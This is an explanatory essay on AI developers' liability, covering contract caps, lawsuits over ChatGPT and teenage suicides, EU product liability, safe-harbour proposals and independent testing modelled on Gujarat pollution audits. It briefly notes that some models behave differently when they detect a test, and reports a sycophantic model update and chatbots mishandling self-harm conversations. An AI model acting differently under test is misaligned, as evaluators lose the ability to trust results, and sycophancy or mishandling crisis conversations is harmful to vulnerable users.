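Suppose a wholesaler pays Anthropic $60,000 a year and lets Claude set the prices in its online shop. One weekend Claude misplaces a decimal point, and the shop sells much of its stock for a tenth of the correct price. The wholesaler loses $1 million on the goods and another $2 million in profit because it has nothing left for its regular buyers.

A business customer first needs a legal basis for a claim. Anthropic never promised that the model would get prices right, so a wrong price probably isn't a breach of contract. A negligence claim would also be difficult, because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses when the businesses could have dealt with the risk in their contract.

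If the wholesaler gets past these obstacles, Anthropic's terms exclude the $2 million in lost profit. The cap then limits recovery of the remaining $1 million to $60,000. The wholesaler therefore recovers at most 2% of its loss, and quite possibly nothing.

This outcome has some justification. Anthropic can't insure a $3 million risk for a $60,000 customer without raising its prices, and the wholesaler could have prevented the loss cheaply by blocking any price cut of more than 30%. But suppose Anthropic's tests had shown that the model often misplaced decimal points. The wholesaler would have had good reason to add that check if it had known, but the standard terms didn't entitle it to the test results.

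Under its terms, Anthropic may suspend the service if the law prohibits providing it, and accepts no liability for the consequences. A business that lost sales because of a shutdown like that of Fable 5 therefore couldn't recover the loss from Anthropic.

### OpenAI's terms as a defence

A developer can also use its terms against people who were harmed. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. In its reply that November, OpenAI blamed his death at least partly on his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, Futurism reported. According to Asianet Newsable, the company relied on its rules about age, its ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, the sole-risk clause and its limit on liability. It also said ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times.

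The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing. PC Gamer quotes his objection that OpenAI was even accusing Adam of violating its terms.

Companies that make physical products also argue that customers misused them, and courts can consider misuse when they divide responsibility. If Adam bypassed safeguards or ignored repeated advice to get help, those facts are relevant. But it is strange to hold a ban on self-harm against someone in danger of suicide, because anyone who needs that safeguard is already breaking the rule. It is also hard to call such use unforeseeable, since OpenAI itself has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal intent.

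As written, the age rule is stronger, because OpenAI requires anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. But the rule protects teenagers only if OpenAI checks their age or parents know about it. Otherwise, its main effect is on any later court case.

### When the law overrides the contract

Consumers keep some rights even if they agree to a contract that waives them. California law governs all three companies' US consumer terms. Under that law, a company can't use a contract to escape responsibility for fraud or deliberate injury, and courts generally don't let it do so for gross negligence either. Most American states also presume that a seller of consumer goods can't limit damages for personal injury, but that rule covers a chatbot only if courts treat it as goods.

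European law protects consumers more firmly than US law. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents businesses from limiting their liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence, and the EU's directive on unfair contract terms treats such limits as potentially unfair. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software released from December 9, 2026, also stop manufacturers from using contracts to avoid them. EU consumers have a legal right to digital services that work as they can reasonably expect. Google's 2024 terms for France refer to a section on this guarantee, whereas its US terms disclaim warranties.

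The developers acknowledge these limits by adding phrases such as "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law". Such phrases are accurate, but they don't tell customers what the law permits. An injured person who reads that the company owes at most $100 may give up, because finding out whether that cap is enforceable requires a lawyer.

These protections are strongest for physical injury. The wholesaler in the example would get little from them, since the law mostly leaves businesses to protect themselves.

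### What can a large buyer get?

A large buyer can negotiate terms that legislators would take years to agree on. A hospital group could require a developer to report how often its model misses drug interactions, warn the group before every update and pay for a switch to another supplier if results get worse. A statute covering all frontier models could hardly be so specific. A contract can also specify the buyer's own tests, and the parties can revise it when the product changes.

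It is hard to know how often buyers get such terms. OpenAI's standard business agreement of May 2025 barred both sides from making public statements about their relationship or the agreement without permission. If a bank negotiated access to safety tests under that agreement, it couldn't announce this without permission, so a smaller company wouldn't know to ask for the same.

Government contracts are easier to see. In April 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for US federal agencies, approved a version of OpenAI's business agreement. It is better for the customer than the standard version in several ways:

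- The agency doesn't have to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims.
- Disputes follow the federal procedure for government contracts instead of going to arbitration, and OpenAI must keep providing the service in the meantime.
- The 12-month cap doesn't apply to death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence.
- The agency gets a refund of unused fees if OpenAI discontinues a service it has paid for.

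However, the agency has no more rights over testing than an ordinary business had under the May 2025 agreement. Once a year it can ask for a confidential audit report on OpenAI's *security* controls, such as those that protect customers' data. The main clauses give it no right to see safety test results or inspect the model. OpenAI must notify the agency of an update that materially reduces what the service can do, and the agency then has five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that made the model more flattering, like the one in April 2025, might not count as such a reduction.

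The improvements come less from bargaining than they may seem to, because federal law already prevents agencies from signing open-ended indemnities and sets the procedure for contract disputes. The federal government, one of the largest customers in the world, relied on general legal rules for much of its protection. Its contract didn't provide safety-test results, which no rule required.

In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to obtain model or system cards, usage policies and a way to report bad outputs when they buy language models. The aim was to ensure that the models were truthful and politically neutral. But developers like OpenAI publish system cards anyway, so the requirement adds little. Large buyers may also want fewer restrictions rather than more safety, as the Department of War did in its dispute with Anthropic.

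Third parties get nothing from any of these negotiations. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement and Google's consumer terms both explicitly exclude third-party rights. A stranger can still be in a better position than a customer, because someone who never accepted the terms hasn't agreed to arbitration or a $100 cap and can sue for the full harm if the law gives them a claim. OpenAI's consumer terms make an exception for its own suppliers and distributors, who benefit from the limits on liability.

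### Can insurers make companies test?

The wholesaler could buy insurance against the loss that Anthropic won't cover. An insurer that would have to pay $3 million has a strong interest in checking the model first. It could refuse cover until the wholesaler had tested the pricing system, or charge less if a person had to approve every large price cut. Insurers have supported safety testing before. Fire insurers helped to fund Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, in the 1890s, when electrical fires were costing them money.

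Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of management and professional liability insurance. Insurers are particularly worried about many customers making claims at once, because a bad update can reach every user of a model on the same day.

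Other companies sell policies made for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses an AI system before offering cover, and the policy can pay out if the system later performs much worse than it did in the assessment. The wholesaler would have to check the terms of such a policy, because a single misplaced decimal point might not count as a general decline in performance.

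The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance with certification. Its standard, AIUC-1, is for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. To keep a certificate, a company must have its agent tested at least every three months for problems such as leaking data, giving harmful answers and making things up. Business customers worry about these problems much more than about the catastrophes listed in SB 53, and the repeated testing suits products that change often. But the certificate covers the company's agent, not the frontier model inside it. A certified customer-service agent may behave well because its maker has added good safeguards to an unreliable model.

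Insurance can also make companies less careful, an effect economists call *moral hazard*. Suppose a safety check costs a company $50,000 a year and removes a 10% chance of a $1 million loss. The check prevents $100,000 in expected losses, so an uninsured company should pay for it. Now suppose an insurer covers everything above the first $200,000. The check then saves the company only 10% of $200,000, or $20,000, so the company would rather skip it.

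The insurer can solve this problem if it can see what the company does. The check saves the insurer $80,000 a year in expected payouts, so the insurer could cut the premium by $40,000 for companies that carry out the check, and both sides would be better off. If the insurer can't tell which companies do so, it has to charge them all roughly the same, which means that careful companies subsidize careless ones and insurance doesn't encourage testing.

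The caps in developers' contracts weaken this incentive where it matters most. An insurer covering Anthropic against the wholesaler's claim would expect to pay no more than $60,000, so it would have little reason to demand expensive tests of how Claude handles prices. The wholesaler's own insurer has $3 million at stake, but it has no contract with Anthropic and no right to see Anthropic's test records. It can test the wholesaler's system from outside, refuse cover or raise the premium.

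### What a testing law would add

If a law made developers publish test results on ordinary failures, an insurer could compare models on the same measure and charge more to cover an unreliable one. Businesses would then have a financial reason to choose a better model. Customers too small to negotiate would get the same figures as a bank, and large buyers could still bargain for more, starting from the published results.

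Published results could also strengthen existing contracts. In both the May 2025 agreement and the federal one, OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" with its documentation. The May 2025 version defines this to include documentation OpenAI makes public. A customer could argue that a system card is part of that documentation, and that OpenAI breaches the warranty if the model fails far more often than the card reports. OpenAI would probably reply that it expressly declines to guarantee accurate output. Lawmakers could settle the question by stating that customers are entitled to rely on the required test results. They would also have to decide whether the cap applies. Otherwise, a customer who proved the results false might still recover no more than a year's fees.

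## Do safety-test records help injured users in court, or protect the developer?

Safety-test records can help either side. In American courts, they mostly help injured users, who can point to bad results and skipped tests, while good results give the developer only a partial defence. New EU rules will help users more, because courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks certain safety requirements. But lawmakers can also let a passed test protect the developer from lawsuits, as Congress did for some medical devices and as several proposals would do for AI.

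### How a test record enters a lawsuit

People like Winters can make three main kinds of claim. *Negligence* means the company was careless and its carelessness caused the harm. A *design defect* means the product's design was unsafe, even if the company took care. *Failure to warn* means the company didn't tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about.

Suppose that in April 2024 OpenAI had run 100 long conversations about health and found that GPT-4o stopped recommending a doctor in 40 of them. If OpenAI had released the model unchanged, Winters could use the result for all three claims. If it had reduced the number to 2 before release, the same records would show that it had been careful. If OpenAI had never run such a test, Winters would need an expert to persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have.

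| **Claim** | **Records that help the injured person** | **Records that help the developer** |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | The developer skipped or shortened a test it normally ran | It tested thoroughly and fixed what it found |
| **Design defect** | A safer version worked about as well | The safer version refused too many harmless questions |
| **Failure to warn** | Testers saw the danger before the injury | Nobody could have detected the danger at the time, or the developer told users about it |

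The classic example of a test record hurting a company in court is *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), in which a California appeals court upheld damages for a boy severely burned when another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel system could leak at around 20 miles per hour, and its engineers knew of cheap fixes. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Those damages punished Ford for selling the car despite what it knew, so a company that had never run the tests might have paid less.

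This gives developers a reason not to look too closely for dangers. A legal duty to test takes away that option, at least for the dangers it covers. California law also limits ignorance as an excuse, because a manufacturer must warn of dangers that were *knowable* at the time, including those it failed to discover.

An injured person who sues in the United States can demand the developer's test records if the lawsuit gets past its early stages. In this process, called *discovery*, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. No American testing law gives customers comparable powers. But the developer can ask the judge to keep the documents confidential, and if the parties settle, other customers may never see them.

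A developer that has followed every testing rule can still lose in court. Safety laws often set only a minimum, so American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care that a jury may find insufficient. Breaking a safety law carries more weight than following one. A California court can presume that a company was careless if it broke a statute, but only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect the kind of person who was hurt. SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, so even a proven violation would probably not help Winters.

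### The week before GPT-4o's release

The best-known allegation about safety testing comes from the case over Adam Raine's death. The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for his parents, alleges that Sam Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on May 14, and moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13. It also alleges that OpenAI then cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The lawyers quote an employee who said, "We basically failed at the process."

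They attribute the one-week figure to "reports", so they haven't yet proved it from OpenAI's own records. In July 2024, when The Washington Post reported on the launch, OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Even if the figure is right, it may not be enough to support the family's negligence claim. Some of the criticism the lawyers cite came from OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. An extra month of those tests might have taught OpenAI nothing about how its model would respond to a suicidal teenager. To rely on the shortened testing, the family has to show that a longer review would probably have found the relevant fault, that OpenAI would have fixed it, and that the fix would have made a difference to Adam.

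The family has stronger evidence on the first of these points. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, also contained new results for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a perfect score on self-harm instructions when tested with single questions, but it scored 73.5% in conversations with several turns. Edelson PC argues that the perfect score had created an illusion of safety.

The gap shows that a better test could find a weakness the old one missed. OpenAI also designed the newer test to be harder in other respects, so conversation length may explain only part of the drop. The newer results came more than a year after May 2024, so they don't show that OpenAI knew about the weakness then. That matters less for a design-defect claim, because the family doesn't have to prove what OpenAI knew.

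Much of that claim concerns instructions rather than tests. According to Edelson PC, ChatGPT's guidelines required it to refuse any request involving self-harm until May 8, 2024, five days before the launch. OpenAI then instructed it to give users space to feel heard, to offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers say a safer design was clearly possible because ChatGPT already refused to reproduce copyrighted text. OpenAI could answer that a flat refusal may leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. A jury could weigh that argument much better if OpenAI had tested both approaches and kept the results.

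In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI expressed sympathy for the family and objected that the original complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively. It said it had given the court the transcripts under seal, along with difficult facts about his mental health and circumstances. It didn't address the one-week allegation there. Like its argument that Adam had broken the terms of use, this reply focused more on the user than on the tests.

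Later plaintiffs have made similar allegations. In a suit over the death of teenager Amaurie Lacey, Tech Justice Law alleges that OpenAI bypassed meaningful safety testing and chose to release powerful products and learn from what happened. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the conversations convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. A test that looks for forbidden instructions would probably not flag conversations like these about Greek ethics.

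Third parties are suing too. Michigan Public (2026) reported on seven suits by families of victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but didn't tell the authorities. This record comes from monitoring a user after release, and it could be more damaging than any laboratory test because it concerns the person who did the harm. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, by contrast, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A flagged account would undermine the claim that OpenAI couldn't have known, but the company might still have had no duty to warn, since American law often doesn't require companies to protect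 strangers from their customers.

### What have the courts decided?

Judges have begun to organise these cases, which does not settle who is right. In February 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The plaintiffs rely on traditional product liability theories (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). Coordination should help them get test records, because one judge can settle a dispute over OpenAI's documents for all the cases.

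In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit against OpenAI over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide, or to pause it while the suit over his mother's death continued in state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether a model tends to encourage self-harm and whether it tends to encourage harm to others are separate questions. He didn't decide either question. But if later judges also separate the two, a good result on a suicide test won't help OpenAI much in a case about violence against others.

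The most useful ruling so far for injured users came in a case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Until then, companies could hope that courts would treat chatbots as services or as speech, either of which would make a defect claim much harder.

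In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The families may have received fair compensation, but no jury judged the chatbots' design, and the public learned little about how Character.AI had tested them. An injured person can therefore get redress from a lawsuit without other customers learning what went wrong. KQED reported that, as of December 1, 2026, the San Francisco families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

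### Eight states sue over safety claims

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy, especially to parents, while rushing from one model to the next without enough safety testing. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

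Test records are well suited to consumer protection cases brought by states. If a developer tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, but its own tests show that it mishandles one in five conversations about self-harm, a state can compare that claim with the test results. The state generally doesn't have to prove that a particular reply caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

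The states want civil penalties, damages and orders requiring changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. Changes to ChatGPT could protect millions of users. But the attorneys general decide what to ask for and when to settle, so injured users have little say.

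OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. It pointed to ChatGPT for Teens, introduced in August 2026 with parental controls and stronger safeguards, and called for industry-wide policies. A judge may decide that the new safeguards make new orders unnecessary, but they can't show that earlier statements were true. Industry-wide policies are a reasonable proposal, but calling for them is a weak defence against an accusation of misleading people.

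These suits could discourage companies from publishing detailed test results. Opponents can quote those results, so a company's lawyers may prefer vague statements or silence. A duty to publish would limit that temptation.

Developers' own warnings are already being used as evidence in another case. In November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes years of warnings by the companies and their leaders, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. A court may find it hard to connect a general warning about the future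 to a specific illegal act, but a company that has publicly described a danger will find it hard to argue that nobody foresaw it.

### Europe's presumption of defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and states explicitly that software, including AI, is a product. As under the old directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new rules make it easier to prove the defect and the causal link, but not the damage.

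Suppose someone in Lyon has Winters's experience with a model released in 2027. Her claim might go like this:

1. She presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as her conversations with the chatbot and her medical records.
2. She asks the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include tests of long health conversations. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.
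3. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
4. The court must presume the same if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect people against the harm she suffered.
5. If the evidence is so technical that she still faces excessive difficulty, the court can help her again. She then has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

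The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might prove, for example, that the chatbot had repeatedly told her to see a doctor.

The right to evidence probably helps an injured user most. Civil courts in much of continental Europe give parties far less access to each other's documents than American courts do. A developer could also no longer safely withhold its tests, because refusing to disclose them would put it at a disadvantage for the rest of the case.

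The presumption based on broken safety rules applies only if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm the user suffered. If a developer illegally skipped a test for biological weapons, that wouldn't help a woman with blood clots, because the rule it broke was meant to prevent mass casualties. She would need a breach of a rule about dangerous health advice. The AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks covers large-scale harm to public health, but lawyers can argue over whether that duty protects individual patients, or even counts as a product safety requirement. The Act's clearer requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A breach of the code of practice wouldn't trigger the presumption by itself, because the code is voluntary.

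It is also unclear whether bad advice can be a product defect at all. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble similarly states that information is not a product. A chatbot is easier to call defective, because its design determines the advice it gives each user, whereas the newspaper only printed its author's mistake. But this will remain uncertain until the courts decide such a case.

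The directive gives developers another defence if scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although EU countries may remove this defence. A developer can't succeed just by proving that its own tests found nothing, because the defence depends on what the best available knowledge could have shown. A developer also can't avoid responsibility on the grounds that a defect arrived after the first sale if it came from an update under the developer's control, such as one that made the model sycophantic.

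Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes. The wholesaler that lost $3 million to a misplaced decimal point would therefore have no claim. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening system would have to rely on other laws, because the directive doesn't cover discrimination.

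In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with such cases. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and to prove that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A study by the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini for the European Parliament, published that July, criticised the proposal for relying on fault and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems. Under strict liability, a victim wouldn't have to show what was wrong with the developer's tests.

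### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

In the United States, a safety review can take away rights that injured people would otherwise have. Whether it does depends largely on the wording of the law, as two Supreme Court decisions a year apart show.

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst as doctors used it to widen Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device through *premarket approval*, its most demanding review. The doctors had used it against the label's advice and inflated it beyond its rated pressure, but Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, arguing that it had designed, made and labelled the catheter badly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court rejected their claims eight to one. Congress had barred states from imposing safety requirements on such devices that differed from the federal ones, and the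 court held that a jury's verdict could count as such a requirement.

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, defended this result by arguing that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved, while the FDA is supposed to weigh both. One jury might therefore drive a useful device off the market. A developer could make the same argument about a model that sometimes gives bad medical advice but persuades many more people to see a doctor in time.

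Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, lost part of her arm after a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it enter an artery. The FDA had approved the drug and its label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the US Supreme Court upheld her award by six votes to three. It did so because Congress hadn't barred state requirements for prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. The court also noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits could reveal unknown dangers.

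The depth of the review can also affect whether injured users can sue. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval and about 20 hours on each review under the quicker process for devices similar to those already on sale. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed claims over a device that had gone through the quicker process, partly because that process checked for similarity more than safety.

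The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, looks more like the law in *Wyeth*. It would override some state testing rules but leave general laws in place, so an injured user could still bring an ordinary negligence or defect claim. The outcome is harder to predict under a law that requires approval, such as the one Sexton wants. If Congress barred states from imposing different "requirements" on approved models without explicitly protecting lawsuits, developers would surely cite *Riegel*.

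AI models are a poor fit for that kind of protection because they change so quickly. Medtronic couldn't alter its approved device in ways that affected safety without going back to the FDA, so it would have been unfair to let juries demand a different one. A developer can usually change a chatbot overnight. Lawmakers could put developers in Medtronic's position by requiring permission to change an approved version, but then a developer that discovered a dangerous fault would have to wait to fix it.

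Federal approval can also make it harder to punish dishonest testing. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients couldn't sue a company under state law for deceiving the FDA to obtain clearance, because policing such fraud was the agency's job. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a user who discovered that a developer had hidden bad results from CAISI might have to rely on CAISI to act.

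### Trading tests for a safe harbour

Other proposals would explicitly protect developers as a reward for testing or disclosure. This protection, called a *safe harbour*, shields a company from some claims if it meets set conditions.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed that the government license private bodies to set standards and certify developers that meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that ordinary liability law works poorly for AI because cases take years, juries are unpredictable, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to foresee. He also argues that specialised bodies could update their standards much faster than courts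 or legislatures could.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, follows a similar plan. In an early version, certification would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, whereas Ball's narrower idea covered only misuse. Supporters hoped this protection would persuade developers to accept outside scrutiny that the state couldn't easily impose.

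The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from many claims when a doctor, lawyer, engineer or financial adviser uses their tools while serving a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that govern the model's behaviour, and update its documentation within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way for the model to fail. The immunity would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. Lummis argues that professionals know their clients and already have a duty to check their tools, but can do so only if developers tell them what the tools can and can't do.

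| **Proposal** | **What the developer does** | **What it gets** | **Who could lose a claim** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dean Ball's framework** | Earns certification from a licensed private body | Protection from claims over customers' misuse | Mostly third parties, such as the victims of a user's attack |
| **SB 813, early version** | Earns certification from a body the state has approved | A defence to injury and property claims | Users and third parties |
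| **RISE Act** | Publishes and updates documentation | Immunity when professionals use the model for clients | Professionals and their clients, except for reckless or deliberate misconduct |

Some of these offers to customers would be worth accepting. A doctor might gain more from prompt notice of a new failure than from the right to sue a developer years later. Developers also have little reason to volunteer for strict outside tests if every bad result can be used against them in court and good results do little for their defense.

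These protections for developers would often leave losses with people who had no part in the arrangement. Under Ball's plan, the Tumbler Ridge families might have no claim against a certified developer, depending on how the law defined misuse. A shooter's estate is unlikely to have enough money to compensate them. Under the RISE Act, a patient could still sue the doctor, who would then bear losses from a model someone else designed. A small clinic would have to judge a frontier model from published documents and pay for the resulting harm if it judged wrongly.

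A certificate may also protect a developer against claims about dangers that the test didn't cover. Suppose a private body tests a model only for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and the developer then uses the certificate to defeat a claim about medical advice, even though the test provides no evidence about the fault that injured the user. Lawmakers could prevent this by limiting the protection to dangers that the body tested for, in the version that caused the harm.

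They could also weaken the protection, so that a certificate only created a presumption that the developer took care. An injured person could then try to rebut that presumption with the developer's internal records. Complete immunity might end the case before discovery, so no one would find out whether the developer had earned its certificate honestly. A presumption gives developers less certainty, but it allows discovery, the one process that regularly gives injured people access to test records.

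Other lawmakers want to make suits easier. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because an AI system acted autonomously. An October 2026 draft in the US House would also ease lawsuits against AI developers. In the Senate, Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue for unsafe design or inadequate warnings. It would also prevent developers from using their terms to waive users' rights, so an injured customer could argue about what the tests showed without first defeating a $100 cap.

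## Who should run the tests, and can their results be trusted?

Test results are most trustworthy when the developer neither chooses nor pays the tester and somebody else repeats a sample of the tests. No government appears to arrange frontier AI testing this way yet. Even an honest tester can miss many problems, because tests cover only a small part of what people do with a model, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

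A customer choosing a model, an insurer setting a premium and a jury hearing Winters's case could all rely on the same tests, so it matters who runs them.

### Four ways to arrange a test

| | **Who chooses the tester** | **Who pays** | **What the tester can examine** | **Who reads the full results** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests itself** | Developer | Developer | Everything, including unreleased versions | Developer |
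| **Developer hires an assessor** | Developer | Usually the developer, sometimes the assessor's own funders | Whatever the contract allows | Developer, and others if the contract allows |
| **Government assigns an assessor** | Regulator, perhaps by lot | A common fund | Whatever the law requires | Regulator and developer |
| **Government body tests** | Government | Taxpayers | In the US, what the developer agrees to; in the EU, what the Commission demands | Government, and usually the developer |

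A developer knows its model best and can test it earliest, but its testers work for a company that wants to launch. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a deadline. Adam Raine's parents allege much the same about GPT-4o.

Hiring an outside assessor helps less than it might. At the end of 2025, most outside assessors had no more access than ordinary users, and some system cards didn't name them. The assessor also has a reason to be lenient. Suppose it charges $500,000 per review and the developer releases four models a year. If the assessor fails the first model and the developer hires someone else for the other three, the assessor loses $1.5 million in work that year, even if its fee for the first review was guaranteed.

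Government testers don't depend on fees. According to Brundage and colleagues, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have found problems that developers fixed before release. But governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and a government that both tests and regulates has a lot of power over a few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggested that regulators might eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise high-risk models. Two years later, American developers still make that decision themselves, apart from episodes like the Fable 5 shutdown.

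### The factory auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the tester comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The plants chose and paid the auditors, and regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but a plant could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 (then about $200), so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

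Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had picked at random.
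- The auditor got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to pay for a proper audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Their auditors falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard 29% of the time, often with a figure just below the limit. The new rules cut false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same season and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

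The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the rules reinforced one another. For example, if a plant can't choose its auditor but nobody checks the readings, it can still bribe the auditor it's assigned. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

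### What carries over to AI

An assessor picked by the AI developer it assesses has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor picked by a Gujarati factory owner, although nobody has shown that AI assessors invent results. Assigning assessors at random and paying them from a common fund would remove their main reason to please the developer.

Repeating a sample of the tests could work even better for AI. Gujarat's engineers had to measure a chimney days after the auditor's visit, when the plant might have been burning different fuel. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model, so a second tester could run the same tests on it.

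Paying assessors for accuracy would be harder in AI testing than in pollution testing. Sulphur dioxide has an agreed unit of measurement and a legal limit, but two honest assessors could disagree about whether a chatbot responded well to a suicidal teenager. A bonus for accuracy would then reward whichever assessor agreed with the person doing the second check. A bonus would make more sense for tests with clear answers, such as whether a model invents court cases.

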